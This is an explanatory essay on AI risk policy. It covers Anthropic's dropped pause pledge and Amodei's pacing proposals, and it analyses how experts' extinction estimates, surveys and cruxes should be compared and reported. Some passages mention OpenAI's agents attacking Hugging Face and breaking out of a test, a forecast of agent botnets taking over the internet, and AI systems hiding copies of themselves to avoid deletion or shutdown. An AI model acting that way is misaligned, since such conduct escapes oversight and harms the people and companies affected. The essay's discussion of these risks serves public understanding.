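Some people accept that the danger deserves attention but want better evidence before any law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took this view in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some kinds of risk. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce the evidence, and they list fifteen ways to do so, including model registers, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

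In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), twenty researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, view the phrase more favourably. They want scientific understanding to guide policy, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. The two groups are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. The evidence dilemma, the question of what to do before the evidence arrives, remains in dispute.

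Demanding proof before regulation amounts to choosing a policy, because it makes carrying on the default. Carrying on has a loss of 100 in one column of the legislator's table, so its supporters need to give her a reason to think the scenario in that column is unlikely. The opposite demand, that developers prove a model is safe before training it, also amounts to choosing a policy. If nobody knew how to prove this, the rule would in effect be a pause, and its supporters would have to justify the losses a pause would cause.

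She can also estimate the value of evidence. At a 30 per cent chance of large danger, her best policy is tests, with an expected loss of 15.5. If she could learn for certain which world she was in, she would carry on in the safe one and pause in the dangerous one, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. Certainty would therefore reduce her expected loss by 12.5, more than twice the loss from tests in the safe world. Real research is slower and less conclusive, so its value to her is at most 12.5.

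This is why people with opposite forecasts often support the same early measures. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue for "low-regret" actions, which would do little harm if the risks are overblown and would prepare the United States to slow AI research if they are not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a far more ordinary future, but *AI as Normal Technology* also makes reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy. They disagree with supporters of a pause about drastic measures, which they think would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In the legislator's terms, they would put the pause's loss in the safe world well above 20. For someone whose estimate is already above the pause threshold, low-regret measures are too weak, so agreement on them will not settle whether to pause.

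### Commitments with conditions and end dates

People who disagree about what AI will be able to do can still agree on a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if a stated test result occurs. Someone who thinks AI will never help an amateur make a pathogen can accept strict safeguards for any model that does, since he expects never to need them. Someone who expects such a model next year gets the safeguards in time. The commitment has to state who runs the test, which result counts, what happens then and how soon, and who may waive it. Under a hypothetical commitment, if outside testers find that a model helps more than 10 in 100 untrained volunteers complete a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory procedure, the developer must withhold the model until new safeguards bring the number below 2 in 100.

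AI companies' first commitments of this kind were much vaguer. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended publishing them that way. He thought a mature understanding of the risks could take decades, so he wanted companies to publish something, find out what was wrong with it and revise it, as they do with software. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it ever settles the questions it has listed as open.

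Anthropic had been trying this since September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Assessing its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported some success. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that the policy had led its own staff to build better filters for dangerous requests, which went into use in May 2025.

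The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe a problem of incentives. A company that declares that a model has crossed a threshold must pay for expensive safeguards or even pause, so it has a reason not to declare it. An outside tester would not have that reason, but would still need a test that can distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one.

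Laws can also set a date for their own expiry or review. Under an expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, a law lapses on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters must win a vote to keep it. Under a review clause, somebody must report on the law by a fixed day, but it stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

An expiry clause on a pause addresses the fear that nobody would be able to lift it, which raised the pause's loss from 20 to 40 in the worked example. But the date may arrive when the danger is greatest, and a rival who knows the date can wait. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that a law will end. In 2001 the American Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. For mandatory tests, a review is probably better than an expiry clause,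 because the tests do little harm in the safe world and an accidental lapse could be very harmful in the dangerous one. The legislator's own estimate should help her set the date. At 30 per cent she is close to the threshold for a pause, and modest news could move her across it, so she should reconsider sooner than someone at 20 per cent.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that pledge.

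Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped and the others didn't, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company also says it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. It cites a RAND report that found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

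In the same document, Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had mostly failed to create agreement about the risks or move other companies and governments to act, as it had hoped. This was partly because the tests were ambiguous and partly because the American government had turned to competition and growth. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. It kept the safeguards already in force.

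How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers had still taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments.

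Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one, because they think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not have honoured. They still see a loss, because a pause by a leading company would have been a costly signal that the danger was real. They expect a much weaker reaction if a company publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Readers can watch for that reaction, since the reports have begun to record changes in the assessed risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

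Evidence that rivals would have followed a pause, as some followed Anthropic's framework in 2023, would count against the company's defence of the change. So would evidence that it could slow down alone without falling behind. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and a company that is winning has more room to stop than one level with its competitors.

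### Amodei's case for slowing down

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

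Amodei proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

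The first two claims can be tested. Independent measures that showed no acceleration since the summer would count against his claim about speed. The botnet forecast expires between March and September 2027. Because he wrote only that agents "could be capable" of this, the absence of an attack would prove little. A better test would be whether agents can do anything similar on a sealed network. His claim about the value of extra time would look weak if developers slowed down for a year and got no better at detecting or correcting dangerous goals.

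Amodei concedes that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that verifying a global agreement would be hard. According to Sinha, he also concedes that companies may be able to game limits on the inputs to AI development. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Sinha thinks verification would be harder than Amodei allows, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Sinha also objects to comparing embedded evaluators with bank examiners, because examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators and keeps some power to redact their findings.

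Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote, and a slowdown that preserved the current ranking of companies would benefit whoever was ahead. These incentives are a reason to want outside enforcement and to check Amodei's claims, but they do not make the claims false. Sinha admits that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March does not fit the theory that the company is capturing its regulator.

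On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and rules for pacing in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

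If the delay leaves Anthropic only slightly behind its competitors, the February argument that a company can't slow down alone without falling too far behind becomes harder to defend, at least for short delays.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied the next day with estimates of what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
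|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these figures as medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the last one is slightly too low. They come from a model built by people who want a stricter policy, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events. Still, they make the dispute more precise, because a supporter of Amodei's plan who thinks a six-week delay adds six weeks of safety now has a specific calculation to answer.

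Lifland and Amodei both take the danger very seriously but disagree about policy. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, which he thinks would buy time and show China that it was serious about a deal. In the worked example, they would be arguing about whether the pause's loss in the dangerous world is nearer to 10 or to 50. They also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes a year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland expects getting the risk very low to take many years. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, is among those who want to go further than either. He wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

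*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also from Mowshowitz's blog, raises the question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, his objection to a pause is that others won't stop, which a treaty with inspectors could address. If not, he objects because of AI's benefits or because he believes developers can build it safely, and inspectors wouldn't change that.

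Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or how he would discover it was wrong. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This commitment is also conditional, but it depends on Anthropic changing its mind. It includes no test, outside judge or deadline. The pledge Anthropic dropped in February had an escape clause and ambiguous thresholds, but outsiders could at least ask whether a model had reached a threshold.

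## Getting experts who disagree to say why

The legislator in the worked example could compare her colleagues' estimates because they were all estimating the same thing. The probabilities of doom in the news are seldom estimates of the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three figures that look comparable, all given in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation by people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

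Williams may not be the most pessimistic of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks regulation or a slowdown is 90 per cent likely and would cut the risk to 1 per cent. His overall estimate would then be 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 1 = 7.9 per cent, lower than Hubinger's. Irving's 50 per cent could cover the next ten years or the next thousand.

### What a quoted probability leaves out

Before comparing two experts' numerical estimates of AI risk, a listener needs to know what event each expert had in mind, by what date and under what conditions, and how the interviewer or pollster chose whom to ask.

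The catastrophe that experts are asked about can be much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. The researchers' examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, so a wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody could qualify. In the late spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict, asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, according to a Bloomberg article carried in Greek by Insider.gr.

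A forecast's dates can change when people repeat it. According to the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "researchers" at Anthropic see a more than 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, the estimate comes from one researcher, Hubinger, and covers "the next decade", which ends in 2036.

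The conditions attached to a question and the choice of audience can change an estimate even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The survey used a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023 with a median of 5 per cent, but told people to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Even before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The extra condition probably raised it, and so did the choice of audience, since people who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are not a representative sample. The answer options mattered too, because someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick "under 5 per cent", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5 per cent.

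Selection bias is easier to overlook when the speakers are eminent. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Palisade says the sample is unrepresentative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

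A large sample is no better than a small one if its members copy one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. But developers train these models on much the same text, which probably includes reports of the surveys of human experts, so the sample is closer to one respondent than to 241 independent ones.

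Experts also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. In the same interview, he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are consistent because his number shows how seriously he takes the danger, and he doesn't claim to have measured it.

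### What the surveys of AI researchers found

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, 15 per cent of those contacted. AI Impacts asked participants how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked each participant one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

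| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

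The answers about losing control contradict the answers about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, since somebody might also use a fully obedient system to make a pathogen. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question names a mechanism.

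Other changes in wording had larger effects. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the 50 per cent date was 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks. They also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is too small to support much of an argument.

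AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent whichever version they saw. This supports the modest conclusion that the typical respondent does not consider the danger negligible.

The table also shows that a median and a mean can give very different impressions of the same answers. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by how many there are. Suppose ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 15.9. Without the two highest answers, the median would still be 5 but the mean would fall to 4.9. One could accurately report either that the typical researcher says 5 per cent or that researchers say 16 per cent on average.

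The choice between the median and the mean can decide a vote. If the legislator treated this event as her large danger, she would carry on if she used the median of 5 per cent but require tests if she used the mean of 16 per cent, because her threshold was 7.7 per cent. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is better if she thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right and wants every answer to count, including the high ones. A reporter with room for one more number can avoid the choice by giving the share of respondents above some level.

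AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3. The median can double even when few people change their answers, because people prefer round numbers. If 49 per cent of respondents say 10 or more and everyone else says 5 or less, the median is 5. If another 2 per cent move up to 10, the median becomes 10. Across the three extinction questions, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent in 2024, so quite a small group may have caused the doubling.

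About one in ten of the people invited to the survey replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it uses to find people to invite. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate every incident of 2026.

A high estimate of the danger doesn't commit a researcher to a policy. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future with faster AI progress, 34 per cent with slower progress and 29 per cent with the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey asked a different question, so the difference between the percentages doesn't measure a change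 of opinion. A researcher can also put the danger at 10 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

Even forecasting specialists can mistake a predicted share of experts for a probability. FRI asked its panel to predict what share of its members would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a rapid-progress scenario. The average prediction was 23 per cent. According to a correspondent quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's report first gave this as the probability that the scenario would happen, then reworded it after critics objected. The two differ because an expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a one in four chance that everyone will.

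### Three attempts to find out why experts differ

In 2022, a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) revealed a wide gap between specialists' views on AI and those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. FRI followed it up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project's 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

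The participants exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the dispute. To be useful soon, a crux had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by about 1 point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. In an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, because the participants had plenty of both.

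The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or a major fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. This question covered a broader range of outcomes than the first, so the longer timescale can't explain all of the convergence, but it probably explains an important part of it.

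The sceptics typically wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and gave little weight to theoretical arguments. OpenAI's agents provided a demonstration of sorts when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although breaking out of a test is less extreme than copying oneself and resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show how much such a demonstration changes their views.

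A second explanation is that many experts on AI know little about AI safety. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares them to experts on cement, who know a great deal about buildings but not necessarily where to put the emergency exits. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and what they thought of its arguments. They fell into two clusters: one saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach if you have more resources and can't be switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

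Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. A survey taken once can't separate the two explanations, and Field's does not measure how much familiarity with the arguments would narrow the gap in estimates. Sceptics in the FRI project studied the arguments for weeks and stayed sceptical, which suggests that the effect of familiarity has limits. By contrast, 55 per cent of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey said that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

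Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the arguments without involving the people who made them. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists and executives talk for hours, and had language models break each guest's argument into premises. The models then compared the optimists' premises with the pessimists' and marked those that could not both be true. They found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments on existential risk.

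The researchers focused mainly on root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled everything else. In the average pair, 40.1 per cent of these were about causes, such as whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one, 25.7 per cent were about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present facts, and 11.1 per cent about values. The dispute between Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies, but Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance to develop them.

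These percentages describe the reasons people gave, not how to close a gap between 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The podcast's host chose the guests, and most of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, which the models had to fill in. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked. That is good evidence that the extraction was accurate, but not that the guests gave the reasons that really move them. Still, FRI reached a similar result by a completely different method. If both are right, a moderator who asks a panel on extinction about its values is spending time on the smaller part of the dispute. The advice would be different for a panel on AI companions, because Koçak and colleagues found that a third of the disagreements on that topic concerned values, such as whether comfort from a machine can be as good as comfort from a person.

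### How to find a crux

*What Are the Real Questions in AI?* suggests looking for cruxes in how soon AI will have large effects, whether a catastrophe could come without warning, whether countries can cooperate, and whether the world is safer with one dominant power or several. "Will AI be dangerous?" can't serve as a crux because it only restates the dispute. The paper's questions are still too broad to settle, but each can lead to one that has an answer. For example, two people who disagree about cooperation could ask whether American and Chinese inspectors will have entered data centres in each other's countries by the end of 2028.

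Someone interviewing two experts can then proceed as follows.

1. Agree on the event, the date and the conditions. If the estimates now match, there was no disagreement.
2. Have each expert write down an estimate before hearing the other's, so that neither adjusts it out of politeness.
3. Ask each of them what they could learn in the next few years that would move the estimate most, and turn the answers into questions that a third person could settle.
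4. For each question, ask both experts how likely a "yes" is, what their estimate would be after a "yes", and what it would be after a "no".
5. Check the arithmetic. The two later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average out to the present one. If they don't, the expert has not yet thought the question through.

FRI collected estimates of this kind, and Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the participants' forecasts for each crux and the code for scoring them.

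In a hypothetical case, Anna puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 30 per cent and Ben puts it at 1 per cent. They consider the possibility that, before 2030, testers will find an AI system that hides copies of itself to avoid deletion.

| | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 1% | 29 | 42 |
| If X happens | 45% | 5.5% | 39.5 | 14 |
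| If X does not happen | 25% | 0.5% | 24.5 | 66 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Anna's odds are now 30/70, or 0.43, and Ben's are 1/99, or 0.0101, so hers are 42 times his. If X happens, hers become 45/55, or 0.82, and his become 5.5/94.5, or 0.058, so hers are then 14 times his.

So if X happens, Anna and Ben move further apart in percentage points and closer together in odds. If X doesn't happen, the reverse is true. They have to decide whether to measure agreement in percentage points or in odds before they can say whether X would bring them closer.

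Odds are the natural measure of how much evidence changes someone's mind. Ben's odds would rise almost sixfold and Anna's would less than double, so Ben would have changed his mind much more. Percentage points matter for decisions, because a policy's expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of the disaster. If both apply the legislator's thresholds, Anna supports tests now and would support a pause if X happened. Ben would carry on in either case, since even his higher estimate of 5.5% is below the 7.7% threshold. A reporter who saw Ben's estimate jump could write that the sceptics were coming round, even though the two experts' policy advice would be further apart than before.

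The table also shows how likely each of them thinks X is. Anna's numbers average out to 30 only if she gives X a 25 per cent chance, and Ben's average out to 1 only if he gives it 10 per cent. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, but expects the other's to move. Anna expects Ben's estimate after the news to average 0.25 × 5.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.75 per cent. Ben expects Anna's to average 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 25 = 27 per cent. The gap between them, measured in percentage points, therefore shrinks on average by about 3 per cent if Anna is right about how likely X is, and by about 10 per cent if Ben is. FRI's figure of 5 per cent for one of its best cruxes is less discouraging by comparison. Any single event observable within a few years is likely to settle only a small part of a disagreement about the rest of the century, so a panel needs several.

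### What two opposed groups agreed on

People who can't change each other's minds can still write down what they agree on. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, imagines AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpassing people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts decades of gradual change. In November 2025, writers from both groups published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

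They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it is a normal technology until somebody builds "strong" artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They think that alignment is unsolved and that a secret explosion of AI capabilities inside a company would be bad. They do not want AI systems in charge of critical decisions, and they support transparency, audits and governments that can follow what the industry is doing.

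They still disagreed about whether strong AI is near and how quickly it would transform the world, and so about drastic policies. Their agreement is conditional, and the method used for Anna and Ben shows why it matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if strong AI arrives by 2030 and at 2 per cent if it doesn't. One thinks its arrival 70 per cent likely and the other 5 per cent, so their overall estimates are 28.6 and 3.9 per cent. Whether strong AI arrives by 2030 is a perfect crux for them, because once they knew the answer, their estimates would be the same.

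The two groups have probably not found one. They can agree that strong AI would not be normal and still hold very different views of how dangerous it would be. They can also agree that alignment is "unsolved" but disagree about how it could be solved. One person may expect engineers to find and fix faults as they usually do, while another expects the first serious fault to leave no chance for a fix. A follow-up in which both groups filled in a table like Anna and Ben's would show how much of the dispute is about dates. Even without a follow-up, a legislator can learn from the statement that people who expect very different futures support audits.

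### How to report a split

Reporters often handle disagreement by quoting one person from each side, which can make experts seem more evenly divided than they are. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists were not evenly divided.

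Telling readers how many experts take each side only partly corrects the false impression left by quoting one expert from each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) gave all participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they were split.

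There is no consensus of that kind on extinction from AI, but a reporter can still misrepresent how opinion is divided. A programme that invites one guest who is sure of doom and one who calls it nonsense leaves out most of the field. In the 2024 survey, 49 per cent of researchers put the risk below 10 per cent, 25 per cent put it between 10 and 25 per cent, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. A panel of four in roughly those proportions would have two guests from the first group and one from each of the others. IBTimes Australia made the opposite mistake by quoting five eminent people who are all alarmed. Its readers learn that these experts differ about the odds, but not that many researchers put the odds much lower.

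Counting the experts on each side is only a first check, because a majority can be wrong and nobody has proven expertise in predicting extinction. The reporter should also ask what evidence each side has for the particular claim at issue. METR has documented that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so "experts disagree about whether AI agents have attacked a company" would be false balance. Whether later systems could kill everyone is a forecast that both sides support with arguments, analogies and a few experiments, so it is accurate to report that experts disagree about it. The report should include the experts' interests too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

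A reporter could say all this in three sentences: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. In a December 2024 survey of published AI researchers, about half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, most of them without a time limit. One in ten of those invited replied." This tells the reader that the two figures describe different events over different periods.

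An official taking advice can do more, because she can choose the question. She can define the event, collect written estimates before the experts meet, and ask about the proposed policy as well as the danger. If she has the same thresholds as the legislator, a disagreement between estimates of 5 and 10 per cent deserves more of her time than one between 10 and 30, because only the first affects her decision.

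## Raising the subject with people who avoid it

People who change the subject when AI risk comes up may not believe in the danger, may have more urgent worries, or may see no point in discussing something they can't affect. A campaigner may take any of these for denial, but each calls for a different conversation. To learn which reasons are common, researchers first need to know how much attention people pay to AI risk, which most polls on AI don't measure.

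### How the answer options change a poll

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the polls with their exact wording.

| Poll | Who answered | What they could choose | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
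| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
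| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% |

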